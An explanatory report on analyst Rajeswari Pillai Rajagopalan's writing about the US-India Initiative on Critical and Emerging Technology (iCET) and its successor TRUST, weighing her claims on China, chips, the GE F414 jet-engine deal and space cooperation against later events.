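# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on the US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology

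## What was iCET, and what has Rajagopalan written about it?

The US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, or iCET, was a programme in which the American and Indian governments tried to get their companies, laboratories and defence industries to work together on advanced technology. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Joe Biden announced it in May 2022 while in Tokyo for a summit of the Quad, the grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Their national security advisers, Ajit Doval and Jake Sullivan, launched it in Washington on 31 January 2023. Two years later, Modi and President Donald Trump replaced it with a successor, TRUST. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, an Indian analyst of space and Asian security, wrote a column about iCET in the week of its launch.

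India's World's *Getting the iCET Done* traces the initiative to a few sentences in the official summary of the 2022 meeting. Much more had been written down by the launch, and most of what outsiders knew came from one fact sheet, the White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023). The fact sheet has six headings: innovation (including AI, quantum technology and high-performance computing), defence, semiconductors, space, scientific and engineering talent, and telecommunications. It lists biotechnology, advanced materials and rare-earth processing as fields for later. The undertakings vary widely in importance. They range from a promise to review a General Electric jet-engine application quickly to a standing invitation for India's space agency to attend a NASA management course.

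Rudra Chaudhuri, who directed the think tank Carnegie India, describes iCET as a framework with eight to ten streams of work, each with its own deals to strike. There was no text of an overall agreement. He wrote *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?* (2023) partly because journalists in both countries kept asking what the deal was. In commercial space, a deal might mean getting licences to Indian startups on time, or winning them an exemption from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export controls on military technology. In quantum computing, it might mean an arrangement between universities. Chaudhuri contrasts iCET with the 2008 US-India nuclear deal, which was a single negotiated bargain, and with the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative of 2012, which dealt only with defence.

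iCET was an ongoing dialogue in which the two advisers met, reviewed progress and set tasks. Ministries, agencies, firms and universities were supposed to do the rest of the work. Between meetings, a standing mechanism was to deal with regulatory barriers and the movement of business people and skilled staff.

Many of those barriers were export controls, the laws that require a government licence before sensitive goods, software or know-how may go abroad. Bhandari (2024), also at Carnegie India, writes that US export controls underlie most of the two countries' technology initiatives because they determine what the parties can transfer, what information they can share and what they can build together. Joint work can be co-production, which means making a foreign-designed system in the buyer's country, either jointly or under licence, or co-development, which means designing the system together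 as well. Export licences are harder to get for co-development, but it is more valuable to a country that wants to learn how the system works.

The national security councils ran iCET, rather than a science or commerce ministry, partly for bureaucratic reasons. Chaudhuri argued in 2023 that the councils did not own iCET but had the power to bring everyone else together. The launch meeting supports his view. The American side included the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation and officials from the State, Commerce and Defense departments, and the Indian side had a similar mix.

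iCET also had a strategic purpose from the start. Ahuja (2024), in *One Year of India – US iCET*, quotes Sullivan calling it "a platform to accelerate our strategic convergence and policy alignment". According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Sullivan openly tied this purpose to China at the launch, saying its conduct had "had a profound impact on the thinking in Delhi" and describing iCET as a strategic bet by the two leaders. The grounds stated in the fact sheet are democratic values, human rights and mutual trust, with no mention of China.

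### From iCET to TRUST

The advisers had planned to meet again in New Delhi later in 2023, but their second full meeting did not take place until 17 June 2024. In December 2023 their deputies held a midterm review and agreed to add critical minerals and other fields, according to the timeline in Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group*. The White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024) also lists clean energy among the fields. By the second meeting, the initiative had produced several smaller bodies: INDUS-X, which links defence startups in the two countries, two task forces on telecommunications, and a regular dialogue on export controls. Sullivan flew to New Delhi for a last round of talks on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Biden left office. That day's White House document, *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening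 Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025), credits the two countries with "significant steps forward".

Outside assessments of iCET were more favourable than one might expect for a programme with so few binding commitments. Carnegie India's *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (2024) argues that specific iCET projects forced deregulation in India and changed how Washington handles export controls. A few months later, Chaudhuri (2025), in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?*, judged that iCET had done better in semiconductors, defence, space and the export-control dialogue than in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. Carnegie India is close to the process (it hosted the first semi-official meeting on TRUST), so the admission about the weaker fields is probably more reliable than the praise.

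Modi and Trump announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) at the White House on 13 February 2025. Carnegie India's timeline treats TRUST as a new name for iCET. *US - India TRUST Initiative (formerly iCET)*, a page from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, presents it as a replacement with a wider scope and lists space, biotechnology and critical minerals among the new domains.

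That overstates how much is new. iCET included space from the start and had added biotechnology and critical minerals by the end of 2023. The main new item is a roadmap, which the two governments meant to finish by the end of 2025, for building American-origin AI infrastructure in India.

The circumstances had changed more than the list of fields. Chaudhuri found in April 2025 that American officials now made a point of describing TRUST as purely bilateral and played down the China argument, and that progress depended largely on a trade agreement. He was also unsure whether the national security advisers would stay in charge. According to the Indian government page, they jointly steer TRUST.

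The trade agreement then became a separate problem. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 per cent, citing India's purchases of Russian oil. By February 2026 relations had recovered enough for the two governments to announce an interim trade agreement. That month India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

TRUST and Pax Silica ran in parallel through 2026. In IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, mentions TRUST as existing collaboration and Pax Silica as the way to deepen it on chips and minerals. In September, the US ambassador launched a TRUST Fellowship. According to IANS's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026), it pays early-career American researchers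 to spend a year on joint projects with Indian institutions. The fellowship is useful but modest compared with the ambitions of 2025.

The Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio's India visit, US National Security Council* (2026) reported in mid-October that a team from the council would probably travel to India to revive cooperation on technology, which suggests that cooperation had weakened. A month later India signed a further Pax Silica declaration on protecting the technologies and supply chains that AI depends on, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The full trade deal was still unfinished on 21 November, when Outlook India's *India-US Trade Deal Nears Finish Line, Jaishankar Says Most Issues Resolved* (2026) reported that India's foreign minister said the talks were in their final stretch. As of late 2026,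 the name iCET is no longer used, TRUST survives as its successor, and some of the work on chips and AI supply chains has moved into a coalition of two dozen signatories.

### Rajagopalan's career

Rajagopalan came to the subject from security studies. ASPI, the institute where she now works, lists her posts in *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*. She was a research officer at the Institute of Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi and, from 2003 to 2007, an assistant director at India's National Security Council Secretariat. The Secretariat later ran the Indian side of iCET, but she had left about fifteen years before the launch, so there is no reason to read her column as an insider's account.

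She then joined the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi think tank, and later directed its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. In 2018 and 2019 she was technical adviser to a United Nations expert group on preventing an arms race in outer space. From 2018 to 2024 she wrote a weekly column for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. She is now a resident senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra.

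Her books include *Clashing Titans* (2012), on military strategy among Asia's great powers, *Nuclear Security in India* (2015) and *Space Policy 2.0* (2017). She has also edited journal issues on technology and future warfare, and in 2020 she co-chaired a group on strategic technologies for India's national science policy. She writes about space as a specialist but about chips as a security analyst, and none of her listed books is specifically about semiconductors or AI.

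### What she wrote

Rajagopalan seems to have devoted only one piece to iCET. ORF's iCET tag page lists two entries under her name, from 4 February and 7 September 2023, but the second is a Marathi version of the first. The Diplomat's iCET tag page lists the same column and one article by someone else. Her ORF colleagues wrote about iCET several times, and Trisha Ray, her former deputy, published a longer brief on US-India technology ties in October 2024. The tag pages list only articles that editors chose to tag, so Rajagopalan may well have mentioned iCET in passing in other columns, but she is unlikely to have written a second full piece on it.

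Rajagopalan's one piece on iCET is *iCET: Strengthening the India-US Tech Agenda*, in The Diplomat (2023), and most of it is reporting. Eight of its thirteen paragraphs only restate the White House fact sheet, often in its own words. They cover the participants on each side, the shared democratic values, the science-agency agreement, the chip task force and the astronaut training. Two more paragraphs, on defence, start from the fact sheet and add a little. The rest is one paragraph on chips, which she builds around a speech by Modi, and four sentences at the end. Rajagopalan is open about her use of the fact sheet and cites it by name three times.

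Rajagopalan's Diplomat column differs from the fact sheet in two places. In the fact sheet, General Electric has applied to "jointly produce" jet engines with India; in the column, it has applied to "jointly develop" them, which is a much bigger promise. The fact sheet also commits the two countries to common standards for trustworthy AI. Rajagopalan mentions the standards but not that they are for AI, so the column's only mention of artificial intelligence is in a list of research fields. These are small slips for a column written within days of the event, but the column is not evidence of what GE asked for or of her views on AI.

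The judgments that are her own come to five:

- The work on chip supply chains is "particularly important for India". Her support is Modi's speech of April 2022, with its forecast that Indian consumption of semiconductors would pass $80 billion by 2026 and $110 billion by 2030.
- Jet engines will be "a remarkable area for cooperation", given India's general weakness in making them.
- The strategic relationship "looks to be set on firm footing".
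- Because of China, New Delhi has begun to drop its old hesitations about embracing the United States, "at least in areas where it maximizes India's benefits".
- China "has received the message".

A sixth candidate is her remark that iCET "is seen as a useful mechanism" for addressing regulatory barriers. She doesn't say who sees it that way, and the fact sheet contains nearly the same idea, so it is safer to count the remark as reporting.

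The fourth judgment is the most important because it makes a claim about why India acted, which the fact sheet does not. Sullivan had said much the same in public that week, but Rajagopalan adds that India's new warmth extends only as far as its advantage. The fifth judgment is the weakest. Her evidence is an editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called iCET a case of "same bed, different dreams", an idiom for partners who want different things. The editorial shows that somebody in Beijing had noticed iCET, but it reads more like a sneer at the partnership than alarm about it. The column makes no recommendations and gives no dates by which anything should happen.

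The source for her reasoning is a text that never mentions iCET, *US-India Technology Sharing*, a short 2023 essay she wrote with Ray for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. In it they argue for joint technology work against China. The omission of iCET is a little odd, because they cite a newspaper story of 11 March 2023, almost six weeks after the launch, yet write of "the absence of US-India joint actions". They may have drafted the essay earlier and updated it, or they may not have counted a new dialogue as action. The essay is good evidence for why she wanted the two countries to share technology, but not for what she thought of this initiative. Because they wrote it together, no sentence can be attributed to her alone with certainty.

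Her other columns and her comments to the press each cover part of the subject. Her author page at *The Diplomat* lists a column of 11 September 2023 on US-India space cooperation, a field she knows well, and one of 20 November on the "2+2" strategic dialogue between the two governments. Another, of 28 September, is about India's practice of holding military exercises with both the United States and Russia, which bears on how closely Washington could expect India to align with it.

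## Why does Rajagopalan want the United States and India to share technology?

Her main reason is China. In the Hoover essay, Rajagopalan and Ray argue that China uses its technology to threaten both its neighbours and the United States, and that India and the United States have mostly responded separately but would do better to respond together. Despite the essay's title, little of it is about sharing technology. Most of the proposals are for coordination, such as banning the same apps, exchanging intelligence or agreeing how to answer a cyberattack. Rajagopalan and Ray bring up American know-how only once, when they propose that India make things it now buys from China.

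### The threat from China

The essay starts from the view that decades of close economic ties carried much technology to China and helped make it a rival. Rajagopalan had touched on this in *The Growing Tech Focus of the Quad* (The Diplomat, 2022), a column that mostly summarises Quad statements. She added that the Quad's talk of trust and transparency made sense given China's history of technology theft, and that recent years had shown the danger of relying too heavily on China for supplies. She concluded that competition with China made the Quad's new interest in technology "much needed". In the Hoover essay, she says more bluntly that the Quad's technology projects are meant to counter China, even though the Quad avoids naming it.

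Rajagopalan and Ray then go through four kinds of threat, beginning with telecommunications. State support allowed the Chinese company Huawei to sell 5G equipment more cheaply than its competitors, which made it attractive to developing countries. They argue that the company's ties to the state leave any network that uses its equipment open to Chinese interference. India and the United States both restricted Huawei at home and warned other governments about it. Rajagopalan and Ray count this as an early but incomplete success. In 2024, Carnegie India noted that several Southeast Asian firms were reluctant to take Huawei out of their 5G networks, which supports the judgment that the success was incomplete.

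The second threat is Chinese apps, above all TikTok. According to the essay, TikTok sends ordinary people's personal data to servers in China and has become a source of news that the Chinese state controls. This goes further than the American government's case, which was about what China could do. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes the worry that Chinese law obliges TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to help with intelligence work and gives the state access to the company's private data. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Beijing was already choosing what TikTok's users saw.

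Semiconductors are "possibly the most pertinent rising threat". Rajagopalan and Ray fear that by 2030 China could have the largest share of the world's chip manufacturing, which would put other countries' military power at risk. They also say that China cannot yet make the most advanced chips, and they illustrate the gap with a comparison: the United States produces 4-nanometre chips and China 12-nanometre ones. (The figures are names for generations of manufacturing process, and smaller means more advanced.)

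Both figures in the comparison are wrong. The essay's own first footnote reports Chinese claims to be making 7 nm and even 5 nm chips, and later in 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made in China. The American figure is wrong because American companies designed 4 nm chips but factories in Asia made them. The Taiwanese company TSMC started 4 nm production in Arizona only around the end of 2024.

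Still, the mistake barely weakens the case for working with India. Nobody expected India to make the most advanced chips soon, and the chip plans in the iCET fact sheet covered only packaging and older, "mature" generations. China's growing share of world production is the better argument, because India could in principle take over some of that production.

On cyberattacks, the fourth threat, the essay's main statistic is misleading. Rajagopalan and Ray write that attacks in the Indo-Pacific rose by 168 per cent between 2020 and 2021. Their source, a blog post by the security company Check Point (2021), compares a single month, May 2021, with May 2020. The company's figures for the whole of 2021, in Check Point's *Cyber Attacks Increased 50% Year over Year*, give a very different picture:

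| Region | Weekly attacks per organisation, 2021 | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,582 | +13% |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,353 | +25% |
| Latin America | 1,118 | +38% |
| Europe | 670 | +68% |
| North America | 503 | +61% |

Asia-Pacific organisations did suffer many attacks, but the number grew at half the worldwide rate of 50 per cent. By the first quarter of 2023, however, attacks were growing faster there than in any other region, and organisations faced 1,835 a week on average against 1,248 worldwide, according to Check Point data cited by the World Economic Forum (2023). The essay's general point that the region has a serious problem is therefore better supported than its figure. All these counts come from the sensors of Check Point, which sells protection against attacks.

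The 168 per cent figure is also not evidence about China. In its post, Check Point blames security gaps from working from home and the pandemic's economic hardship, which it says pushes people to crime.

The essay's evidence against China consists of specific incidents. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley, on the disputed border in Ladakh. Rajagopalan and Ray write that during the tensions of 2020 and 2021 Chinese "advanced persistent threat" groups (skilled and usually state-backed hackers) attacked India's transport sector and the electricity grid of the state of Maharashtra. They also cite long-running espionage connected with the South China Sea, against Southeast Asian governments and Australian defence contractors. The titles of their two sources on the Indian cases use milder words. One is about a China-linked group that "targets" the power sector,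 and the other is about a ministry that told carmakers and the highways authority to tighten security after "threats". It is alarming for hackers to probe or enter a grid's computers, but "attacked" may lead readers to think they cut the power.

### What the two countries should do together

India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps soon after the Galwan clash, and it kept Huawei out of its 5G network. The United States restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China and passed the CHIPS and Science Act to support its own industry. Rajagopalan and Ray concede that the Indian app ban was partly aimed at a domestic audience, but they call it "quite prescient". They think joint action is missing, which is a little hard to reconcile with their own account of how the two governments campaigned against Huawei.

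They argue that joint measures work better than unilateral ones. They offer no evidence for this as a general rule, and it is probably truer of some measures than of others. If one country refuses to sell China a machine for making chips and another sells it, the refusal achieves little. But a ban on an app works in the country that imposes it, regardless of what other countries do. They themselves call India's unilateral measures "effective".

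Rajagopalan and Ray suggested that the United States join India in banning Chinese apps. They wrote that it had not banned TikTok, which was true for the general public, but Congress had already ordered the app off federal government devices in December 2022. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok altogether unless its owner, ByteDance, sold it. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement, and ByteDance closed a deal on 22 January 2026. The American companies Oracle and Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together own 45 per cent of the new American business, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent.

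This may not have changed much. The new company licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data, although the 2024 law rules out cooperation with ByteDance on operating such an algorithm. Gordon (2026) points out in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years earlier. FDD, a Washington think tank, gives its verdict in the title of its brief, *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026). In May 2026 Senator Markey (2026) complained that the company had disclosed little about its safeguards.

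The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in a July 2026 opinion that federal employees may have TikTok on their official devices again because ByteDance no longer controls the app. The opinion relies on a letter from the new company's own lawyer for information about the safeguards.

So the United States agreed with the essay about the problem with TikTok but chose a different solution. It also settled the terms with Beijing, with no visible role for India. Germany and Austria now want something similar. Constantin (2026), in *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*, reports that they called in November for European owners to take over TikTok's EU business because of the Chinese state's access to data. India saw the problem early, as Rajagopalan and Ray claimed, but it banned TikTok, while these governments are asking for a sale.

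Rajagopalan and Ray's larger proposal is friendshoring, or moving supply chains out of a rival's territory and into friendly countries. The United States would help India design and manufacture systems that now come from China. They quote Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, who said in March 2023 that India could become a key supplier across the whole electronics supply chain. She also said that Washington was not seeking "technology decoupling" from China, a goal that Rajagopalan and Ray consider difficult in the short term. They argue that the United States would have to provide much of the necessary technology because India lacks it. They don't specify which technology, on what terms, or why the companies that own it would agree.

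A dispute over laptops in August 2023 showed how quickly the two countries' interests can diverge. India suddenly required licences for imported laptops and tablets, saying it needed "trusted hardware and systems", which was close to the essay's own reasoning about dependence on foreign suppliers. American officials objected on behalf of their computer industry, and India postponed the rule. This account comes from *Economic strategies of the US and India are difficult to 'converge'* (2024), a commentary in Global Times, a Chinese newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but it draws on Reuters reporting.

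Rajagopalan and Ray want the two countries to build a joint deterrent against cyberattacks in stages. The countries would start by consulting each other, sharing intelligence about Chinese activity, conducting joint investigations and exchanging methods for protecting critical infrastructure. Next they would agree on which attacks are serious enough to call for retaliation, and whether the victim should retaliate alone or jointly with the other country. They would also commit publicly to respond, and would cooperate against private hackers anywhere in the world, to show China their capacity and resolve.

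The essay's example of "retaliation" is publishing the details of an attack, which is milder than the word suggests. Even so, the United States has a policy of "defend forward", or stopping threats at their source, while India's posture is mainly defensive. The essay describes India's offensive abilities as "modest" and aimed mostly at Pakistan. Sharing intelligence would be useful to both countries and commit them to little, but a public promise to respond together is closer to an alliance, and India has traditionally avoided alliances. The essay leaves joint retaliation to "a later stage" but doesn't explain how India would reach that stage.

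### Russian weapons

Rajagopalan's second reason for sharing technology concerns Russia. In June 2023 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, visited New Delhi and agreed a defence "road map" that, according to the South China Morning Post's *India, US boost defence ties with Russia, China in mind*, could bring faster approvals for advanced weapons and joint production in India. APLN, a network of security specialists to which she belongs, reproduced her comments to the newspaper in a notice titled *India, US Boost Defence Ties With Russia, China in Mind*. She said strategic thinkers had long argued that if the West wanted India to change its foreign policy, it would have to make "a conscious decision to share defence technologies" so that India need not rely on Russia. She added that the United States seemed to be "coming to the same realisation". She attributes the argument to others, but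 the word "realisation" suggests she agrees with it.

A country that needs Russian spare parts to keep its aircraft flying has to avoid quarrelling with Moscow. There is evidence that India's dependence on Russian arms was falling. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, found a year into the war in Ukraine that Russian arms supplies to India had been declining for several years while supplies from Western countries such as France rose. The shift began before the war, and according to Stimson, India was also growing wary of Russia's closeness to China.

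The second half, that India would then change its foreign policy, is much less certain. An India with fewer Russian weapons would be freer to disagree with Moscow, but it might use that freedom to stay on good terms with everyone. India also has ties to Russia beyond weapons. The tariff dispute of 2025 was about Russian oil, which American defence technology could not have replaced. Any change would also be slow. Carnegie India thinks India's military diversification will take decades, and India will need Russian support for the weapons it already has, including its S-400 air-defence missiles.

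### "Same bed, different dreams"

Rajagopalan's case depends on the two countries seeing China in roughly the same way, and the Hoover essay says that they "broadly agree on the threat". In The Diplomat, she claimed that the "China factor" was wearing down India's old hesitation about the United States. Other scholars support her. After Modi visited Washington in June 2023, Mohan (2023) wrote in *The Biden-Modi Paradox* that China would be a decisive factor in the partnership, although neither government mentioned its role in bringing them together. Dolla (2025), a professor of Chinese studies in New Delhi, argues that the outcome of the US-China technology race also matters to India because of its continuing border conflict with China.

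The Chinese article that she quotes at the end of her column disputes how deep the agreement goes. She calls it a Global Times editorial, but the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies republished it as a commentary by Liu Zongyi, one of its South Asia specialists. In *US-India iCET, a microcosm of 'same bed, different dreams'*, Liu argues that India wants American technology and money to develop faster and replace China in supply chains. Washington, according to Liu, wants to enlist India against China and Russia but will fail, because India values its autonomy and cannot move away from its Chinese neighbour. Liu also doubts that the United States will share much technology, because it fears that India could grow into "another threat", as China did.

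Rajagopalan quotes the phrase without answering the argument. The point about sharing is awkward for her because the Hoover essay begins by explaining how trade and technology transfer helped create a dangerous rival. An American official could conclude that Washington should be more careful next time. The essay never explicitly gives the obvious reply, that India is a democracy with its own reasons to fear China.

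A column in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also raised this objection, calling iCET an "unequal partnership" in which India wanted growth while the United States pursued geopolitical goals. Parts of the column follow the Global Times article almost word for word, so it is hardly an independent opinion.

Carnegie India, which is much friendlier to iCET, tentatively identified a similar difference in a 2024 paper. "For some in the United States", the question was whether India could help to win the technology race with China. India's main motive was "seemingly" its own economic development: manufacturing, skills and links between the two countries' innovators. But the paper also lists aims that both could share, such as coping with Chinese overproduction and making India less dependent on any one arms supplier.

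Friendshoring works fairly well despite this difference. A factory in India gives American buyers an alternative to China and gives India an industry, and neither side needs to adopt the other's reasons. When the American company Micron decided to build a chip-packaging plant in Gujarat, it wanted a site outside China and India wanted a chip industry. Liu describes the same bargain, and even says that both governments want India to rely less on Russia, which supplies about 70 per cent of the Indian air force's equipment. Rajagopalan's own claim is compatible with mixed motives, since she limited India's new warmth to areas where it stood to gain.

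Joint cyber retaliation and a change in India's policy towards Russia are harder to defend. Both would require India to take risks for American priorities, and a government mainly interested in development has little reason to do that.

The American motive is a difficulty too, because if Washington shares technology mainly to compete with China, it will do so only as long as it sees India as useful in that competition. Chaudhuri found that American officials under Trump were already playing down the China argument.

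## What did she expect in chips, jet engines, space and AI, and what happened?

Rajagopalan made few testable predictions. She thought cooperation on chips and jet engines was important but didn't say how far it would get, and the dates in her space columns came from officials. The projects have gone best in space and reasonably well in chips. The jet-engine deal, which she singled out in 2023, still seems to have no signed contract.

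### Chips

Skilled engineers first design a chip's circuits with software, which requires no factory. A fabrication plant, or "fab", then builds the circuits on silicon wafers. Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafers, seals each chip in a case with electrical contacts, and tests it. A fab usually costs several times as much as a packaging plant and is much harder to run. iCET aimed at packaging and at "mature nodes", the older manufacturing processes (usually 28 nanometres and above) still used to make most of the chips in cars and household appliances.

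About a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, mostly for foreign companies, but in early 2023 the country had no large commercial chip fabrication plant. Rajagopalan reported in The Diplomat that the two countries' industry associations would write a "readiness assessment" of what India could do soon and what would take longer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the full version in February 2024. According to the assessment, India had good prospects in packaging and older types of chip, provided that the government kept its policies stable.

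Rajagopalan quoted Modi's forecast that Indian chip consumption would reach $80 billion by 2026. That looks too high, because the Indian government later put the market at $45–50 billion in 2024–25, though it still expected $100–110 billion by 2030. Demand is also a weak argument for making chips in India, because a phone factory there can buy its chips from anywhere. Modi was speaking to investors he hoped to attract, and Rajagopalan repeated his figures without asking whether they supported his conclusion.

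The first big result came within five months of the launch. In June 2023, during Modi's visit to Washington, the American company Micron announced a $2.75 billion packaging plant for memory chips at Sanand in Gujarat. Micron was to pay up to $825 million, the Indian government half of the total and the state of Gujarat a fifth. Micron expected to start operating the first phase in late 2024 but did not open the plant until February 2026. Two American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment made smaller commitments during the same visit. Applied Materials promised a $400 million engineering centre, and Lam Research offered to train 60,000 Indian engineers.

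By August 2025 India had approved ten chip projects worth about ₹1.6 trillion ($18 billion). More than half of that money was for a single fab at Dholera in Gujarat, which the Indian company Tata is building with Powerchip of Taiwan to make chips of 28 nanometres and above. Most of the other projects had partners from outside the United States or no partners. India had announced its subsidies in December 2021, before iCET existed, and an offer to pay 70 per cent of the cost would have interested Micron without iCET. Rajagopalan was right that chips mattered greatly to India, but iCET was probably a minor cause of these projects.

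### Jet engines

When iCET was launched, General Electric was asking the American government for permission to make fighter engines in India with Hindustan Aeronautics (HAL), the state-owned aircraft maker. Rajagopalan welcomed the proposal because India was weak in this field. She did not name the engine, but it was the F414, which is meant to power the Tejas Mk-2, an Indian fighter still in development, and the first versions of the AMCA, a planned stealth fighter.

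Very few countries can make a good fighter engine. Chopra (2026), a retired Indian air marshal, explains the main difficulties in *F414 "Trap"*. The gas that drives the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades, which also spin at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. Manufacturers make each blade from a single crystal of nickel alloy because hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals. They also give it internal cooling channels, drill tiny holes in it with lasers and add a coating that keeps out heat. The compressor at the front has to keep working when the aircraft turns sharply and the incoming air becomes turbulent.

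Much of this knowledge is in the manufacturing process, so a country can't learn to make an engine just by owning a finished one. Companies and governments therefore guard the knowledge, and others try to steal it. According to Business Standard's *An unfinished mission* (2026), China learned to make reliable jet engines only in the late 2010s, after enormous spending and some espionage. In November 2022, two months before the iCET launch, an American court sentenced Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal engine technology from GE's aviation business.

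Rajagopalan was right about India's weakness in jet engines. India has been trying to build its own since 1986. Its Kaveri engine was supposed to power the first Tejas, but it was too heavy and produced too little thrust, and the government separated it from the fighter programme in 2010. A version without an afterburner may now power drones. *Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India's next-generation fighter engine* (Pasricha, 2026) reported in August that every frontline fighter India builds still has a foreign engine.

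The F414 proposal would transfer about 80 per cent of the engine's technology to HAL, including, according to Chopra, single-crystal blades, laser drilling and coatings for the hottest parts. The percentage is hard to interpret because it could refer to the number of parts, their share of the engine's value or the number of processes, and these could give very different figures. Still, the offer seems to go further than usual. The American government had already let GE share engine technology with countries such as South Korea, and *GE Aerospace and HAL Celebrate 40 Years of Partnership* (Delling, 2025) quotes a GE executive as saying of the Indian agreement, "We were asked to push the limit in terms of technology transfer." The executive was praising GE's own deal at the time of an Indian air show, but the processes included in the transfer support the claim.

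The deal would still be co-production. HAL would learn to make an engine that GE had already designed, but not how to design the next one. India has turned to Europe for help with design. Pasricha reports that France's Safran and Britain's Rolls-Royce are competing to develop a more powerful engine with India for later AMCAs. Safran promises a complete transfer of technology, and Rolls-Royce also offers Indian ownership of the intellectual property. Rajagopalan's phrase "jointly develop" describes these offers much better than it describes GE's.

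The negotiations with GE have been slow:

- **June 2023.** GE Aerospace (2023) announced a memorandum of understanding with HAL during Modi's state visit. It covered the "potential" joint production of F414s, and GE still needed an American export authorisation. By the end of August the proposal had cleared Congress.
- **February 2025.** HAL had hoped to conclude a deal by March, according to Oneindia's *HAL Advances GE-F414 Engine Deal Negotiations With US Company*. But Kadidal, of the defence publication Janes, understood that the two companies had not yet agreed which technologies GE would hand over.
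- **April 2026.** The companies said they had "reached agreement on technical matters", in a statement carried by Asianet Newsable's *GE Aerospace, HAL reach pact on technical matters for F414 co-production* (2026). The Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg, described this as clearing the way for a final contract.
- **June 2026.** Indian newspapers reported that GE wanted roughly three times the expected price. Deccan Chronicle's *India's 5th Generation Fighter Jet Programme Hits Roadblock* (2026) gives the original estimate as ₹70–80 crore per engine (about $8–9 million) and the new quotation as more than ₹200 crore.

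HAL's own forecasts were unreliable. In Outlook Business' *India-US Deal to Produce F-414 Jet Engines to be Sealed By March*, HAL's chairman said that the technology talks were finished and only the commercial terms remained. The March deadline also passed without a deal.

It is unclear how much of the deal the price increase affects. Rana (2026), in *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters*, says that GE sought the higher price for engines for the AMCA prototypes, which Chopra says need only about ten. A small batch can cost far more per engine than a long production run. Chopra applies the increase to the whole programme, and says that GE also wanted an investment of more than $800 million in an Indian production line. Before the 2023 memorandum, GE had already committed to build 99 F414s for the Tejas Mk-2. If each cost ₹200 crore, the engines alone would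 cost nearly ₹20,000 crore, or more than $2 billion, compared with about ₹7,500 crore at the original estimate.

Neither company appears to have announced a signed F414 contract by 1 December 2026, almost four years after Rajagopalan's column. Washington kept its promise to review the application quickly, and the two companies then spent nearly three years on the technical terms. Chopra points out that India has little bargaining power on price because it designed both aircraft around the F414, and changing the engine now would require a redesign and years of new flight tests. Rajagopalan welcomed the deal because India is weak in engines, but that weakness also lets GE ask for more money.

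News reports can make the deal look further along than it is, because India has binding contracts for a different GE engine, the F404. This older, less powerful engine is for the Tejas Mk-1A. India ordered 99 in 2021 for $716 million and another 113 in November 2025 for about $1 billion. These are ordinary purchases, the first made before iCET, yet they have gone badly. Rana reports that the first engine arrived in March 2025, a year after the first finished aircraft was due, and that by June 2026 GE had delivered only six, one of which failed inspection. HAL claimed damages for the delays.

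Deliveries then picked up. According to Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace to deliver 5 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026), GE was due to send five more F404s by 31 December, which would bring the year's total to 20. GE plans to deliver 30 a year from 2027, and at that rate it would finish the two orders in the early 2030s.

iCET also led to INDUS-X, the programme for defence startups that began in June 2023. It brings together companies, investors and the two militaries, and sets joint technical challenges for startups to solve. A White House statement of December 2024 mentions one on tracking objects in orbit. In February 2025 Modi and Trump announced a successor, INDUS Innovation. Rajagopalan's column came too early to discuss INDUS-X, though it mentions the hackathons and pitch sessions from which the idea grew. These are cheap ways to introduce companies to each other, and they matter much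 less than the engine deal unless one of the militaries starts buying the products in quantity.

### Space

Rajagopalan's iCET column lists the space plans without comment: training an Indian astronaut at NASA, bringing companies into NASA's commercial Moon deliveries, and cooperating on defence against asteroids. She said more in two later columns for the same magazine. In *India-US Space Cooperation Gets a New Fillip* (September 2023), she recalled that NASA had offered a few years earlier to train India's astronauts, but India had chosen Russia. She therefore found the new plan to train them in Houston "remarkable".

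She also explained why India signed the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon, in June 2023. India had traditionally worked with non-aligned countries and insisted on legally binding rules negotiated by all states. Rajagopalan thought it changed course out of pragmatism, because the alternative was a lunar programme led by Russia and China, which was "no real option" for India. This is better analysis than anything in the iCET column, because it gives a specific reason for the decision and does not assume that India had warmed to the United States.

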